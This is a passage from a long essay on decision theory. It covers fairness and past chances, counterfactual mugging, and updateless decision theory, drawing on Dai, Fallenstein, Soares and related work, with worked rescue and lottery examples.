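Fairness is a more persuasive reason to care about the past. *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2015) describes a hospital with one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have equal rights to treatment. One will live and the other will die, whatever the hospital does. Yet many people would rather hold a lottery than simply give the kidney to either patient.

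The economist Peter Diamond used a case of this kind in 1967 against John Harsanyi's version of utilitarianism, under which all three options are equally good. Expected utility theory can't accommodate the preference either, if the outcomes include only who gets the kidney. The lottery's value would be ½ · U(Ann) + ½ · U(Bob), and an average of two numbers can't exceed both of them.

Machina describes a mother with one treat who would rather toss a coin than choose between her two children, Abigail and Benjamin. The coin favours Abigail. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and argues that she should toss again. She refuses because he has had his chance. If she had to choose as though the decision tree began now, she would have to agree with Benjamin, and the loser of the next toss could make the same argument.

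In their 2025 paper, Bradley and Stefánsson explain why a second toss would be unfair. If the mother tosses again only when Abigail wins, Benjamin has a one-half chance of winning the first toss and a one-quarter chance of losing it and winning the second. His total chance is three-quarters, and Abigail's is one-quarter. If the mother tossed again whoever won, she would never hand over the treat. They think this explanation is compatible with another, which is that the treat belongs to Abigail once she has won.

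Not everyone behaves like the mother. Suppose one of two households already holds the ten red tickets in a lottery, and someone must distribute the ten blue ones. Most people give all the blue tickets to the other household, to even out the chances. If they then learn that a blue ticket has won, but not which one, splitting the blue tickets equally is the fair choice from that point on. Anyone who always splits them at that point gives the first household a three-quarters chance of winning overall, just as a second toss would favour Benjamin.

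Andreoni, Aydin, Barton and colleagues (2018), in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, found that this kind of reversal was the most common pattern in a laboratory experiment. Before the news, participants chose what was fair at that point, and afterwards they switched to what was fair from then on. To test whether this was inconsistent, the experimenters looked at whether participants wanted to commit in advance and what they planned for each contingency. The results strongly supported the view that participants had consistent preferences that don't depend only on consequences. This is some evidence that people care about fair procedures, but it doesn't show that most people share the mother's view of what a past chance settles.

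Even if the mother is right, the reason is that Benjamin had a chance, not that she had an earlier opportunity to decide. If the children's father had tossed the coin and left before she arrived, she would have the same reason to give Abigail the treat. Or suppose a doctor could have held a lottery for the kidney last night but forgot. She had an earlier opportunity to decide, but Bob had no chance, so she should hold the lottery now, as should a colleague who has just taken over the case. Diamond's case shows that the number of survivors may not be all that matters, but it gives no reason for two doctors to treat the same patients differently because only one of them could have decided earlier.

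Bradley and Stefánsson also discuss a version in which the agent can either give a good to one person or toss a coin between two others, with the winner getting slightly less of it. She prefers the toss because spreading the chances more evenly is fairer. After the toss, though, she could do slightly more good by ignoring the result and giving the good to the first person. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this would destroy the benefit the two others received when she gave them a chance, so she still has a reason to respect the result.

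Nothing she does after the toss can change the past. But if she was always going to ignore the coin, the toss never gave the two others a real chance.

### Value that depends on what could have been

*Counterfactual Desirability* turns these observations into a general theory. Bradley and Stefánsson begin with the economist Paul Samuelson, who argued that because a coin can't land both heads and tails, what would happen on tails should not affect how we rank the possible results of heads. The philosopher John Broome likewise asked how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does.

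Bradley and Stefánsson find two ideas in this argument. Ethical actualism is the claim that only what actually happens matters, so if Ann gets the kidney, it makes no difference whether Bob could have got it. Separability is the claim that the value of what would happen under one condition is independent of what would happen under another. Neither implies the other, and expected utility theory needs both. Samuelson's remark may make ethical actualism attractive, but it is not enough to support separability.

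Their own theory extends one by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which the desirability of a proposition A is

Des(A) = Σ_w Des(w) · Prob(w | A).

The desirability of a proposition A is the average desirability of the possible worlds in which A is true, weighted by how likely each one is if A is true. Bradley and Stefánsson add counterfactual propositions, such as "if the coin had landed tails, Bob would have got the kidney". Suppose a world in which one patient gets the kidney has desirability 1 if the other patient never had a chance of getting it and 1.1 if the other did. Giving the kidney directly to Ann or Bob then has desirability 1, and holding a lottery has desirability 1.1 whoever wins. The agent who prefers the lottery maximises desirability, although no utility function defined only on who gets the kidney can represent her preference.

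Sometimes the counterfactual concerns the agent's own choice. In another of their examples, someone turns down a secure job for a more exciting one and ends up unemployed. Being unemployed may be worse for her because she could have chosen the secure job and regrets that she didn't. Someone who lost the only job on offer would not have this regret. Here, having had the earlier choice affects how good the outcome is because it affects how the person feels. In the rescue, however, the regret would be the official's. If she changed routes to avoid it, she would be changing the villagers' prospects to protect her own feelings.

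Bradley and Stefánsson do not accept that past risks matter in every case. In their 2025 paper, they reject Machina's answer to the Allais problem. Once the pass is open, route A removes the risk of saving nobody, however uncertain the previous night was. Someone who dislikes risk or fears regret therefore has the same reason to take route A whether or not there was an earlier risk. Bradley and Stefánsson favour giving up Reduction instead. If Clara must issue a binding order in the evening, she may order route B. If she will be able to decide in the morning, she may plan from the start to take route A. She then carries out her plan, so she is dynamically consistent.

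This conflicts with the outcome-only view much more directly than Diamond's case does. As of the evening, each route offers the villagers the same chances whether Clara chooses before or after the news, yet her ranking of the routes depends on when she will choose. The defence is that only a choice made after the news can give her certainty. That may be a good reason if she values certainty when she chooses, but it does not improve the villagers' prospects as of the evening.

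### Can the past be part of the outcome?

A defender of expected utility can reply that these cases describe the outcomes too coarsely. "Ann gets the kidney after a fair lottery" and "Ann gets the kidney without a lottery" are different outcomes. If the first has higher utility, and the same holds for Bob, then choosing the lottery maximises expected utility.

But if every difference in history can create a new outcome, any pattern of choices can be made to satisfy independence. Even Clara's choices could then satisfy the axiom, so it would give her no guidance. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to redescribe the outcomes or give up the axiom in Diamond's case. They add that including a past chance process in an outcome arguably goes against the spirit of consequentialism, even if it satisfies the formal definition.

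The same problem came up in a 2026 online debate about the independence axiom. Critics compared the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians can drop without contradiction, and argued that an agent can likewise drop independence and avoid exploitation by keeping to her plans. Others replied that expected-utility maximisers also keep to their plans, so this advantage is no argument against the axiom. One participant asked what would count as a violation if outcomes can always include more detail. Another suggested an Allais case in which the money goes to a charity and the chooser never learns the result. Disappointment can't explain her choices then, so if she still shows the Allais pattern, she probably cares about the risk itself. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises Hammond's 1988 paper and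 reports that he considers his 2022 article on "prerationality" an advance on it.

One way to keep the axiom from becoming empty is to check separately whether the agent cares about the added detail. Many people would give something up so that Ann receives the kidney after a fair lottery rather than without one. This suggests that the lottery belongs in the description of the outcome. If a rescue official wouldn't let even one more villager die to make it true that she had no earlier chance to choose, that fact doesn't belong in the description, and she can't use it to explain why she changes routes.

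### Counterfactual harm in medicine

Statisticians have a similar dispute about the maxim "first, do no harm". Some interpret it as a utility function that gives more weight to killing a patient who would otherwise have lived than to saving one who would otherwise have died. On this interpretation, evaluating a treatment requires knowing what would have happened to each patient without it.

*The Application Matters* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, tests this idea with a game of Russian roulette. The standard gun has six chambers and the new one seven, and each has one bullet. Switching to the new gun lowers the risk of death from 1/6 to 1/7. If the results of the two guns are independent, 6 players in 42 would die with the old gun and live with the new one, and 5 in 42 would live with the old gun and die with the new one. If a life saved counts as +1 and a death caused as −2, switching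 has an expected value of

6/42 · 1 − 5/42 · 2 = −4/42.

Maximizing the utility function therefore means keeping the more dangerous gun. Koch and co-authors reply that this can be reasonable in medicine, where a doctor might prefer standard care to avoid causing harm. In response, the post interprets the Hippocratic instruction "to help, or at least to do no harm" as a commitment to respect each patient rather than a formula for choosing treatments. It also quotes the physician Louis Lasagna, who objected that following the maxim literally would require doctors to deny important treatments to everyone.

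The calculation also depends on whether the same people would die with either gun. If everyone who would die with the new gun would also die with the old one, switching would kill nobody who would otherwise have lived, and its value would be +1/42. In medicine, trials that give each patient only one of two treatments can show how many die on each, but usually can't show how many patients would die on one and live on the other.

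The rule's recommendation also depends on history. If the seven-chamber gun is the standard one, switching to the six-chamber gun has a value of 5/42 · 1 − 6/42 · 2 = −7/42, so the recommendation is again not to switch. Two hospitals with identical patients and the same two treatments available could therefore each have to keep their current treatment, even though one treatment kills more people.

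## How does judging whole plans lead to updateless decisions?

Most of the officials who wanted one thing in the evening and another in the morning cared about something besides the expected number of survivors, such as certainty or a fair procedure. But an official who only wants to save as many people as possible can face the same conflict if what happens in one case depends on what she would do in another. The islanders already put her in this position, because they would help in the north only if the service would protect them in the south. In the best-known example, the plan that was best beforehand does no good by the time she has to act on it.

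### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a meeting with Omega, a completely honest predictor. Omega has tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and now asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you were someone who would pay the $100 after tails. You will never meet Omega again, and paying will change nothing else in the world.

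Before the toss, a plan to pay has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a plan to refuse has an expected value of zero. If you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract that would cost you $1,000 if you refused to pay. But you first hear of the game after the coin has landed. Nesov stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so you can't assume you are collecting the $10,000 in another branch of a quantum multiverse.

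One reader compared this to a lottery with a $10,000 prize and two tickets left, at $100 each. While you are out, your neighbour buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Other readers agreed that you should pay him but noticed differences. You will still be neighbours, and he may do you similar favours again. It's also unclear whether he would have withheld the prize from someone unwilling to repay him. The comparison therefore makes paying look attractive partly for reasons that don't apply to Omega.

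### The same problem in lives

Suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin overnight. If it lands heads, ten people will be in danger in the morning, and the official on duty can rescue them. If it lands tails, 100 other people will be in danger, and only the predictor can rescue them. It will rescue them only if it foresaw that the official would not rescue the ten after heads.

| Plan | Saved after heads (0.5) | Saved after tails (0.5) | Expected lives saved |
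|---|---|---|---|
| Forgo the rescue after heads | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Rescue the ten after heads | 10 | 0 | 5 |

In the evening, Ada prefers to forgo the rescue. This doesn't depend on her attitude to risk, because each plan has an even chance of saving nobody, and they differ only in whether they otherwise save 100 people or ten. Even Clara, who gives extra weight to certainty, would agree with her. Boris arrives in the morning and learns that the coin landed heads. He will save ten people if he goes out and nobody if he stays.

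In the flood, a plan's value split into a separate part for each report because the result in each world depended only on how the official responded to the report there. That condition fails here because no official acts in the tails world, yet the number of people saved in it depends on what the plan prescribes after heads. When Boris updates, he leaves the tails world out of his calculation, so he no longer counts any of the advantage of forgoing the rescue.

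The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a plan to forgo the rescue raises the probability that the predictor saves the hundred by d. The plan loses ½ × 10 = 5 expected lives and gains ½ × d × 100 = 50d, so it is better whenever d is greater than 0.1.

A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a rival predictor that rewards people who would refuse to pay. In the rescue case, let p be the prior probability of meeting a predictor that saves 100 people if the official would rescue the ten in the original game. The expected value is then 50(1 − p) for forgoing the rescue and 5(1 − p) + 100p for rescuing the ten. Forgoing is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 0.31. Ada therefore can't judge the plan without deciding how likely each kind of predictor was.

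### The missing premise

The outcome-only view may seem to lead directly to the conclusion that Boris should forgo the rescue. Forgoing it is the better plan as of the evening, and on the outcome-only view, that plan is as good for Boris, who had no chance to adopt it, as it is for Ada.

But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the outcome-only view doesn't determine which probabilities to use. By the evening's probabilities, forgoing the rescue would save 50 lives in expectation and going out would save five. By Boris's probabilities after the news, forgoing it is certain to save nobody and going out is certain to save ten. He can prefer to go out purely because of the outcomes, and would do so whether or not he had been on duty the night before. To conclude that he should stay, we have to add the premise that an agent should still score plans with the prior probabilities after the news.

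The independence axiom doesn't imply this premise. Ada maximises the expected number of survivors using the evening's probabilities and Boris does so using the morning's, so both satisfy the axiom. The axiom constrains how an agent ranks prospects given her probabilities, but it doesn't determine whether she should update them when she learns something. In Fallenstein's defence of expected utility, the agent ranks actions by her updated probabilities. Fallenstein ends by asking whether the agent should apply the theory afresh at every choice, or choose once among complete plans and stick to the best.

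The premise would follow if Boris's choice had to agree with the best plan as of the evening. In the flood case, he could meet this requirement by updating. Here he can't both update and follow that plan, so he needs a reason to give up one rather than the other. Someone who thinks only present evidence should guide a choice will update and depart from the plan.

Boris may never even have held the prior probabilities himself. In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), a blogger who would pay Omega asks where the calculation's two probabilities of 0.5 come from. Someone who hears about the game before the toss has them. Boris learns the rules and the result together, so he never knew the rules while thinking that heads and tails were equally likely. If he uses the prior, he is using probabilities he would have had if he had heard about the game earlier.

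In a 2022 comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), the researcher Scott Garrabrant writes that every argument for utility he knows assumes or implies that once you observe something, you stop caring about the worlds where the observation went differently. This is true of Hammond's argument, in which the agent must choose as though the decision tree began where she now stands. Gustafsson's principle of Prospect Guidance has a similar effect, because after heads it forbids Boris to stay as planned when he prefers the prospect of going out. An official who scores plans with the prior therefore can't use either argument to show that Clara is irrational.

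An agent who ranks complete plans by their expected utility under the prior still satisfies the independence axiom when she compares the prospects those plans offer. *On The Independence Axiom* therefore goes too far in treating updateless choice as a reason to reject independence. The agent only needs a different reason to accept the axiom, such as the direct appeal of Fallenstein's example, in which the chance that Omega will cancel the game makes no difference to which bet is better.

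In a comment under the same post, Wei Dai recalls that updateless decision theory grew partly out of doubts about the independence axiom. In 2009, he pointed out that uncertainty about who or where one is doesn't satisfy the axiom, and he wrote up the theory two months later.

### Dai's theory

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) is about how to design the program that makes an AI's decisions. The program, S, receives a string X, containing all of the AI's memories and sensory data, and returns a string Y, its decision. Dai asks what would follow if S returned Y on input X rather than something else, instead of asking which world the AI is probably in.

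Any other program that runs S, or a logically equivalent version of S, on X would also get Y. Dai treats each possible universe as a program with S somewhere inside it. The choice of Y then makes a difference in every universe where something works out what S does with X, including one where a predictor does this and the AI never receives X.

For each possible output Y, the AI estimates how the universes it cares about would run. It then returns the output with the highest value of

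Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) · U(E₁, E₂, …)

where E₁ is a history of the first universe, E₂ a history of the second, and so on. P_Y is the probability of that combination of histories if S returns Y. At no point does the AI set the probability of a universe to zero because it conflicts with X. The input only determines which of its possible decisions the AI is now making.

Dai applies this to a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for the money after heads. The AI starts with $100. If S returns "give $100" on the input "heads", the AI ends up with nothing after heads and, if the predictor is accurate, $10,100 after tails, for an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it has $100 either way, so giving is better on average by $4,950, the same figure as Nesov's.

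Dai leaves two large problems open. The AI needs probabilities for mathematical facts, such as what a predictor's program will return, and Dai assumes that it has a "mathematical intuition" that supplies them. Someone also has to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. Dai calls expected utility a temporary placeholder for the right way to handle mathematical uncertainty, and in the 2026 comment he says that, as far as he knows, this problem is still open.

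The original theory also chooses only the output for the input the AI has received. The formula McAllister gives, which chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, comes from a later version. The change matters when responses to different inputs have to be coordinated. Suppose two officials who reason identically receive letters numbered 1 and 2, and must go to different valleys without talking to each other. If each chooses a complete mapping, both can choose "north for letter 1, south for letter 2", provided they break ties the same way. If the official with letter 1 chooses only her own destination, she has to guess what the other will do.

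### When the theory agrees with Bayes

Dai uses an urn containing five red and five white balls to show that an updateless agent still takes ordinary evidence into account, even though she never changes her prior. As each ball is drawn, an AI has to give a probability that it will be red. The AI's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears.

Consider its answer after one red ball. Of all the equally likely orders that begin with red, four-ninths have another red ball next and five-ninths have a white one. If the AI answers p, the contribution to its average score is therefore proportional to

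4 · log p + 5 · log(1 − p),

which is highest when p = 4/9. Someone who updates on the first ball gives the same answer, because four of the nine remaining balls are red.

The AI's sum still includes the orders that begin with white, but its answer after a red ball can't affect its score in them. The blogger cousin_it (2010), in *Another attempt to explain UDT*, makes the general point that worlds the decision can't affect only add a constant to the total. So the best answer is the same whether the agent includes them or not.

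The updateless and updateful choices are therefore the same whenever the agent's response to her observation makes no difference in worlds where she would observe something else. The flood and urn cases meet this condition. In the coin case, the tails world adds 50 expected lives if the official would forgo the rescue and none if she wouldn't, so leaving that world out changes the choice.

### Fallenstein's simpler version

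Dai's agent has to reason about programs, which is cumbersome for small problems. Fallenstein later set out a toy version, called simple updateless decision theory (SUDT), that leaves out the programs.

Fallenstein's first example is a more extreme counterfactual mugging. Omega has tossed a coin with only a 1/1000 chance of heads, and it has landed heads. You can choose H, which leads Omega to build a friendly AI that will bring about a good future, or T, which leads it to destroy the world. Before the toss, Omega predicted what you would choose after heads. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have built the friendly AI if it had predicted T, and destroyed the world if it had predicted H.

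| Part of SUDT | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible worlds, w | Everything that doesn't depend on the agent's choices | Heads; tails |
| Prior, P(w) | The probability of each world before any observation | 1/1000; 999/1000 |
| Situations | The information, including memories, with which the agent may have to choose | Omega reports heads |
| Actions | The options in each situation | H; T |
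| Policies, π | Rules that give an action for every situation | "Choose H"; "choose T" |
| Outcome function, o(w, π) | Everything the agent cares about that results from a policy in a world | A good future or a destroyed world |
| Utility, u | The value of each outcome | 1 for the good future, 0 for the destroyed world |

The agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

Σ_w P(w) · u(o(w, π)).

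Because the outcome in a world depends on the whole policy, it can be affected by a prediction about an action that the agent never gets to take. "Choose H" leads to the good future only after heads, so its value is 1/1000, while "Choose T" leads to it only after tails, so its value is 999/1000. SUDT therefore recommends T, although the agent has just learned that T will destroy the world she is in.

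Fallenstein acknowledges that when the problem is set up this way, it is hard to see why anyone would object to choosing T. SUDT doesn't represent the fact that Omega asks its question only after heads. For the same reason, the formalism can't justify the choice, since the premise about prior probabilities is already in the formula as P(w). If the agent used her updated probabilities there instead, H would have a value of 1 and T a value of 0.

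### Choosing a policy against a blackmailer

In the coin cases, the agent gives something up in one world for the sake of another. The argument for choosing whole plans is stronger when she doesn't have to make this trade. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a wealthy AI that trades on the stock market. An honest researcher who can perfectly predict the AI's actions has obtained its source code and written a computer virus that would crash the market. If the virus goes off, the AI and the researcher will each lose at least $150 million. The researcher can release the virus and demand $100 million, which the AI must pay within a day to prevent the crash. But the researcher is cautious and will release the virus only once quite sure that the AI will pay.

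Suppose the AI follows causal decision theory and learns that the virus has been released. Paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so it pays. The researcher foresees this and therefore releases the virus. If the AI were certain to refuse, the researcher would never release it, and the AI would lose nothing.

Soares and Fallenstein propose policy selection. The agent compares complete mappings from observations to actions, picks the best one, and only then looks up the action for what it has observed. The best policy here is to refuse, so the AI would refuse even if it found that the virus was out, though with a perfect predictor it would never face that situation. The splitting formula fails differently here than in the coin cases, because it takes each world's observation as given, while here the policy determines whether the AI observes the virus.

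A less reliable researcher might sometimes release the virus against an AI that refuses to pay. If the loss is exactly $150 million, refusing is still the better policy as long as the researcher releases the virus less than two-thirds as often against an AI that refuses as against one that pays.

Soares and Fallenstein note that conditioning on what one observes is usually the best policy anyway. They argue that agents who select policies do better when the two methods differ, because such an agent can always act as if she were conditioning on her observations, whereas an agent who conditions can't always carry out the best policy. This is hard to dispute in the blackmail case, since the AI that would refuse keeps its money. In the rescue, however, selecting a policy does better only on average, as judged in the evening. After heads, the official who updates saves ten people, while the one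 who selects a policy saves nobody.

Chris Leong and cousin_it independently suggested a symmetrical version of counterfactual mugging that removes this difference. Suppose that ten people need the official's rescue whichever way the coin lands, and that the predictor saves another 100 if it foresaw that she would forgo the rescue after the opposite result. If she always forgoes it, 100 people are saved whether the coin lands heads or tails, compared with ten if she always goes out. Yet whatever the predictor has done, going out saves ten more people in the world she is in. In this version, even if she cares only about what actually happens, she can see that updating leads to a worse result. In the original version, the people who benefit from her policy exist only in a world that she knows isn't hers, so she needs a further reason to count them.

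### Why comparing plans is not enough

To forgo the rescue, Boris has to compare plans instead of acts and also set aside what he has observed. The name "policy selection" suggests only the first requirement, but *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows that the second is needed too.

In an ordinary causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects. A mechanised graph also has a node for the rule that governs each variable. One node represents the agent's act, and another represents her decision rule, which determines how she would act on each observation. A predictor's forecast depends on her rule rather than on her act. We can therefore ask separately whether she is choosing an act or a rule, and whether she keeps her observation in the calculation. If Boris counts only the effects of what he chooses, his options compare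 as follows.

| | Boris uses the news that the coin landed heads | Boris sets the news aside |
|---|---|---|
| He chooses an act | Going out saves 10 more | Going out saves an expected 5 more |
| He chooses a rule | Going out saves 10 more | Forgoing the rescue saves an expected 45 more |

He forgoes the rescue only if he both chooses a rule and sets the news aside. If he compares rules but uses the news, the prediction no longer matters to him, because he knows he isn't in the world where it would have saved anyone. If he sets the news aside but chooses only an act, he treats the prediction as something he can't affect, so he still sees no benefit in staying. MacDermott and colleagues therefore prefer the term "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

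Their own example is a game with two transparent boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if a predictor, who is right 99 per cent of the time, predicted that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. An agent who updates would take both boxes on seeing the million, so the predictor usually leaves the second box empty and her expected winnings are about $11,000. An agent who would take only the second box on seeing it full can expect $990,010.

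Whether they follow causal or evidential decision theory, agents take both boxes if they update and only the full one if they don't. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat updating as a separate question from whether to rank options by their effects or by what they are evidence for. Updatelessness doesn't always lead identical agents to cooperate. Suppose two of them play a game in which each can cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, she gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Neither observes anything before choosing, so updating makes no difference. An agent who follows the updateless version of causal decision theory still defects, because changing her own rule has no physical effect on her twin's. To reach mutual cooperation, she has to treat both choices as results of the same computation, which Soares and Fallenstein consider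 the other main idea in Dai's theory. If the prediction physically depends on Boris's rule, he needs only a reason to keep using the evening's probabilities after he has heard how the coin landed.

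## Should you follow a plan you never had the chance to adopt?

Ada doesn't need such a reason if she can bind herself in the evening. Suppose she locks the boathouse and throws the key into the river. The predictor then foresees that nobody will rescue the ten people after heads, so locking up saves an expected 50 lives, compared with five if she leaves the door open. In the morning she may want to go out, but she can't. She decided while she still held the evening's probabilities, so she never has to use them after hearing the news.

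An agent doesn't need an updateless theory to see the point of binding itself, because doing so is an act with ordinary effects. According to *updateless decision theory*, a summary on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate took place, agents who follow causal or evidential decision theory refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, but would see the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. An AI that can rewrite its own decision procedure can bind itself without any external device. If it expects a counterfactual mugging tomorrow, it does better on average by turning itself today into an agent that will pay.

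Fallenstein adds an entry fee to show what you can lose by not doing this. You must pay $1 before the toss and $100 if the coin lands tails, and in return you get $10,000 if it lands heads. The plan is worth $4,949, a dollar less than in the original game. Someone who chooses afresh each time, without looking ahead, pays the dollar and then refuses to pay the $100. Omega foresees the refusal, so the player loses a dollar however the coin lands. If she looks ahead, she keeps her dollar but misses a game worth $4,949.

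This is a good reason to become someone who pays. It is less clear that this reason makes paying the right choice for someone who could still refuse. If a powerful being rewards people who would choose irrationally, becoming such a person can be rational, but the later choice may still be irrational.

Philosophers disagree about what to conclude when an agent has no way to bind herself. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) recounts cases from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which standard decision theory leads such agents to make disastrous series of choices. The three defend the theory by arguing that a rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. If they are right, the poor average result of officials who update is no objection to updating, because the problem is that those officials can't bind themselves. Meacham argues that this defence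 has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and rejects it.

Supporters of updateless decision theory (UDT) want a theory under which an agent acts as if she had already made every commitment worth making. They don't want to rely on her actually binding herself either, because she often gets no chance to do so and can't work out in advance what to do in every situation she might meet.

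### When nobody could have committed

Boris came on duty after the toss, so he had no chance to bind himself before it. In a more extreme case, nobody ever had that chance. Suppose Omega tells you that it tossed a coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed heads. It landed tails, so Omega now asks you for $100. You and everyone else have always seen a blue sky, so anyone who might have bound you to pay already had evidence that paying would bring no reward.

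In 2010, Fallenstein held that you should refuse in a case like this. On that view, the only good reason to pay in counterfactual mugging is that you would have wanted to turn yourself into someone who pays, and here nobody has ever had a motive to make that change.

In the original example, someone builds an AI. A million years ago, Omega calculated a very distant digit of pi, which the AI can't work out. Omega now shows the AI a button. What the button does, and what Omega has already done, depend on the digit and on Omega's prediction of the AI's choice.

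| | If the digit is even | If the digit is odd |
|---|---|---|
| The AI would press the button | Earth survives, and the star Alpha Centauri has turned purple | A doomsday device destroys the solar system now |
| The AI would not press it | Omega destroyed the Earth a million years ago | Earth survives |

Someone who lived before Omega acted would consider the two columns equally likely. Humanity has a 50% chance of survival whatever the AI would do, but if the AI would press the button, humanity gets another million years even if it doesn't survive. She should therefore build an AI that presses it. A creator who lives today can see that Alpha Centauri isn't purple, which lets her rule out an even digit. If the digit were even, the star would be purple if the AI would press the button, and she wouldn't exist if it wouldn't. Fallenstein thought she should let the AI use this knowledge, so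 that it leaves the button alone.

The first version of the example had no purple star. The creator's only evidence was that she existed, and readers pointed out that she could also exist if the digit were even and the AI would press. To rule out an even digit, she had to assume that the AI wouldn't press, as if its choice could settle a digit of pi. Fallenstein conceded that this was a bug and added the star to fix it.

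Fallenstein held that the best action given yesterday's information can differ from the best action given today's, and that an agent who switches between the two ends up worse off. On this view, following yesterday's plan is the least bad option. But this doesn't justify following a plan that would have looked good a million years ago to someone who knew almost nothing. When an agent acts, she should ignore only what she learned after deciding to become updateless. Fallenstein asked whether the AI should press the button even if Omega had used the first digit of pi, which everyone knows is 3.

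This doesn't have to make a plan's value depend on when the agent could have chosen it, even though Ada stays at home and Boris goes out. Fallenstein could say that going out is better for both once they know how the coin landed, and that Ada stays only because she has locked the boathouse. But if she had only resolved to stay and could still go out, her reason for staying would be that she had an earlier chance to decide. Fallenstein's later argument for expected utility was against reasons of that kind.

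Someone probably could also have had a motive to commit. One reader observed that you can know the sky is blue without knowing what its colour implies. Until Omega explains the rules, blue might be the winning colour or the losing one. If you think these are equally likely, a plan to pay whenever you have the losing colour is worth as much as in the original game, even though you know the sky is blue.

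Omega made its prediction long ago, so whether this gives you a motive to commit depends on your decision theory. Stastny's *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* illustrates this with a milder case, in which Omega made its prediction shortly before the agent committed. If she was following causal decision theory when she committed, she won't pay, since her commitment can't have caused the prediction, but if she was following evidential decision theory, she may pay, because her commitment is evidence of what Omega predicted.

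### An early end or a late one

Fallenstein's example was a reply to Dai, who thinks that the lack of an earlier opportunity makes no difference. Dai's argument concerns the Great Filter, the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever prevents almost all dead matter from giving rise to a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy. Humanity has already passed the filter if it is early, perhaps because life rarely begins, but will probably fail to get through if it is late. The philosopher Nick Bostrom hoped that probes would find Mars sterile, because fossils there would suggest that the early steps are easy and that the filter lies ahead.

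Dai's *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* (2010) compares two scenarios. In one, Omega will toss a fair coin and wipe out humanity if it lands heads. Omega will do this either in one minute or in five years, depending on which it predicts you will choose in four years and 364 days. You now want your future self to choose the later date, because it gives everyone five more years if the coin lands heads. Dai argues that your future self should choose it.

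In the other scenario, Omega hid a doomsday device in the solar system a million years ago, predicted whether you would press a button today, and tossed a coin. After tails, it did nothing. After heads, it destroyed the Earth at once if it had predicted that you wouldn't press, and otherwise set the device to destroy the Earth when you press. Dai thinks you should press, because this scenario has the same structure as the first. Before the toss, humanity has an even chance of survival whether or not you would press, but pressing adds a million years of history if the coin lands heads.

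Someone who reasons from the fact that she is alive will see the choice very differently. If she is going to refuse, and Omega predicts correctly, the coin can't have landed heads, because then she would never have been born. She is therefore sure to survive if she refuses, but may die at once if she presses.

A reader of *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* objected that you can commit yourself years ahead in the five-year scenario but not in the million-year one. That difference doesn't affect the comparison of plans, because a late end is still better than an early one when judged before the toss. It matters only if the reason to choose the late end is that your earlier self would have committed you to it. Someone who accepts only this reason should treat the two scenarios differently, but someone who already scores plans by the prior probabilities should treat them alike.

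Another reader objected that she doesn't exist in universes with early filters and so can't affect them. The objection holds for any real filter, because nothing we do now can change how easily life began. In Dai's scenario, though, the date of the Earth's destruction depends on a prediction of her choice, so her decision rule matters even in a world where she is never born. Dai adds that the scenarios aren't meant to resemble decisions we actually face.

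Dai also concluded that if we would choose a late filter over an early one, it makes no sense to treat evidence of a late filter as the worse news. Hanson agreed that late filters are better from what he called a "God-view". But we already know that we exist and have passed every filter so far, so he found it discouraging to learn that the biggest ones lie ahead. He wrote that what he might have wanted to commit to before the universe began was not very relevant to what he now calls bad news. Dai then admitted to not really knowing why we call anything good or bad news, and said the conclusion about late filters might be wrong.

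Hanson's reply is convincing because judging news and choosing a plan are different tasks. One reader defined bad news as information that lowers expected utility, given everything one already knows. We already know that humanity has come this far, so learning of a late filter can only lower our expectations for its future. Another reader described a patient who sees a doctor about a headache and learns that she has a brain tumour. The news is terrible, but going to the doctor was a good decision. Similarly, someone can press Dai's button and still hope that no filter lies ahead.

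### Minds that never exist

By 2014, Fallenstein had come to agree with Dai that you should press the button, and to think that you should pay under the blue sky. This was partly because of the idea of an l-zombie, or logical zombie. In philosophy, a zombie is an imagined human body that behaves like ours but isn't conscious. An l-zombie lacks even a body. She is a person who could have existed but doesn't, because nobody ever runs the program that would compute her thoughts, including the thought "I think, therefore I am". Since it never runs, she has no experiences.

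Fallenstein doubts that there are any l-zombies. The universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain probably exists somewhere. But we can't be certain of this, so Fallenstein asks how people should reason in a world where most possible minds never exist.

An l-zombie would reason that she is conscious and must therefore exist, and she would be wrong. If you can't rely on that reasoning either, you should conclude that you are almost certainly an l-zombie, since in a small universe they vastly outnumber real people. Fallenstein avoids this conclusion by comparing the results of everyone reasoning this way. Many l-zombies reach a false conclusion, but nobody experiences their mistake. Everyone who actually has the thought "I exist" is right, so nothing terrible follows from allowing the inference.

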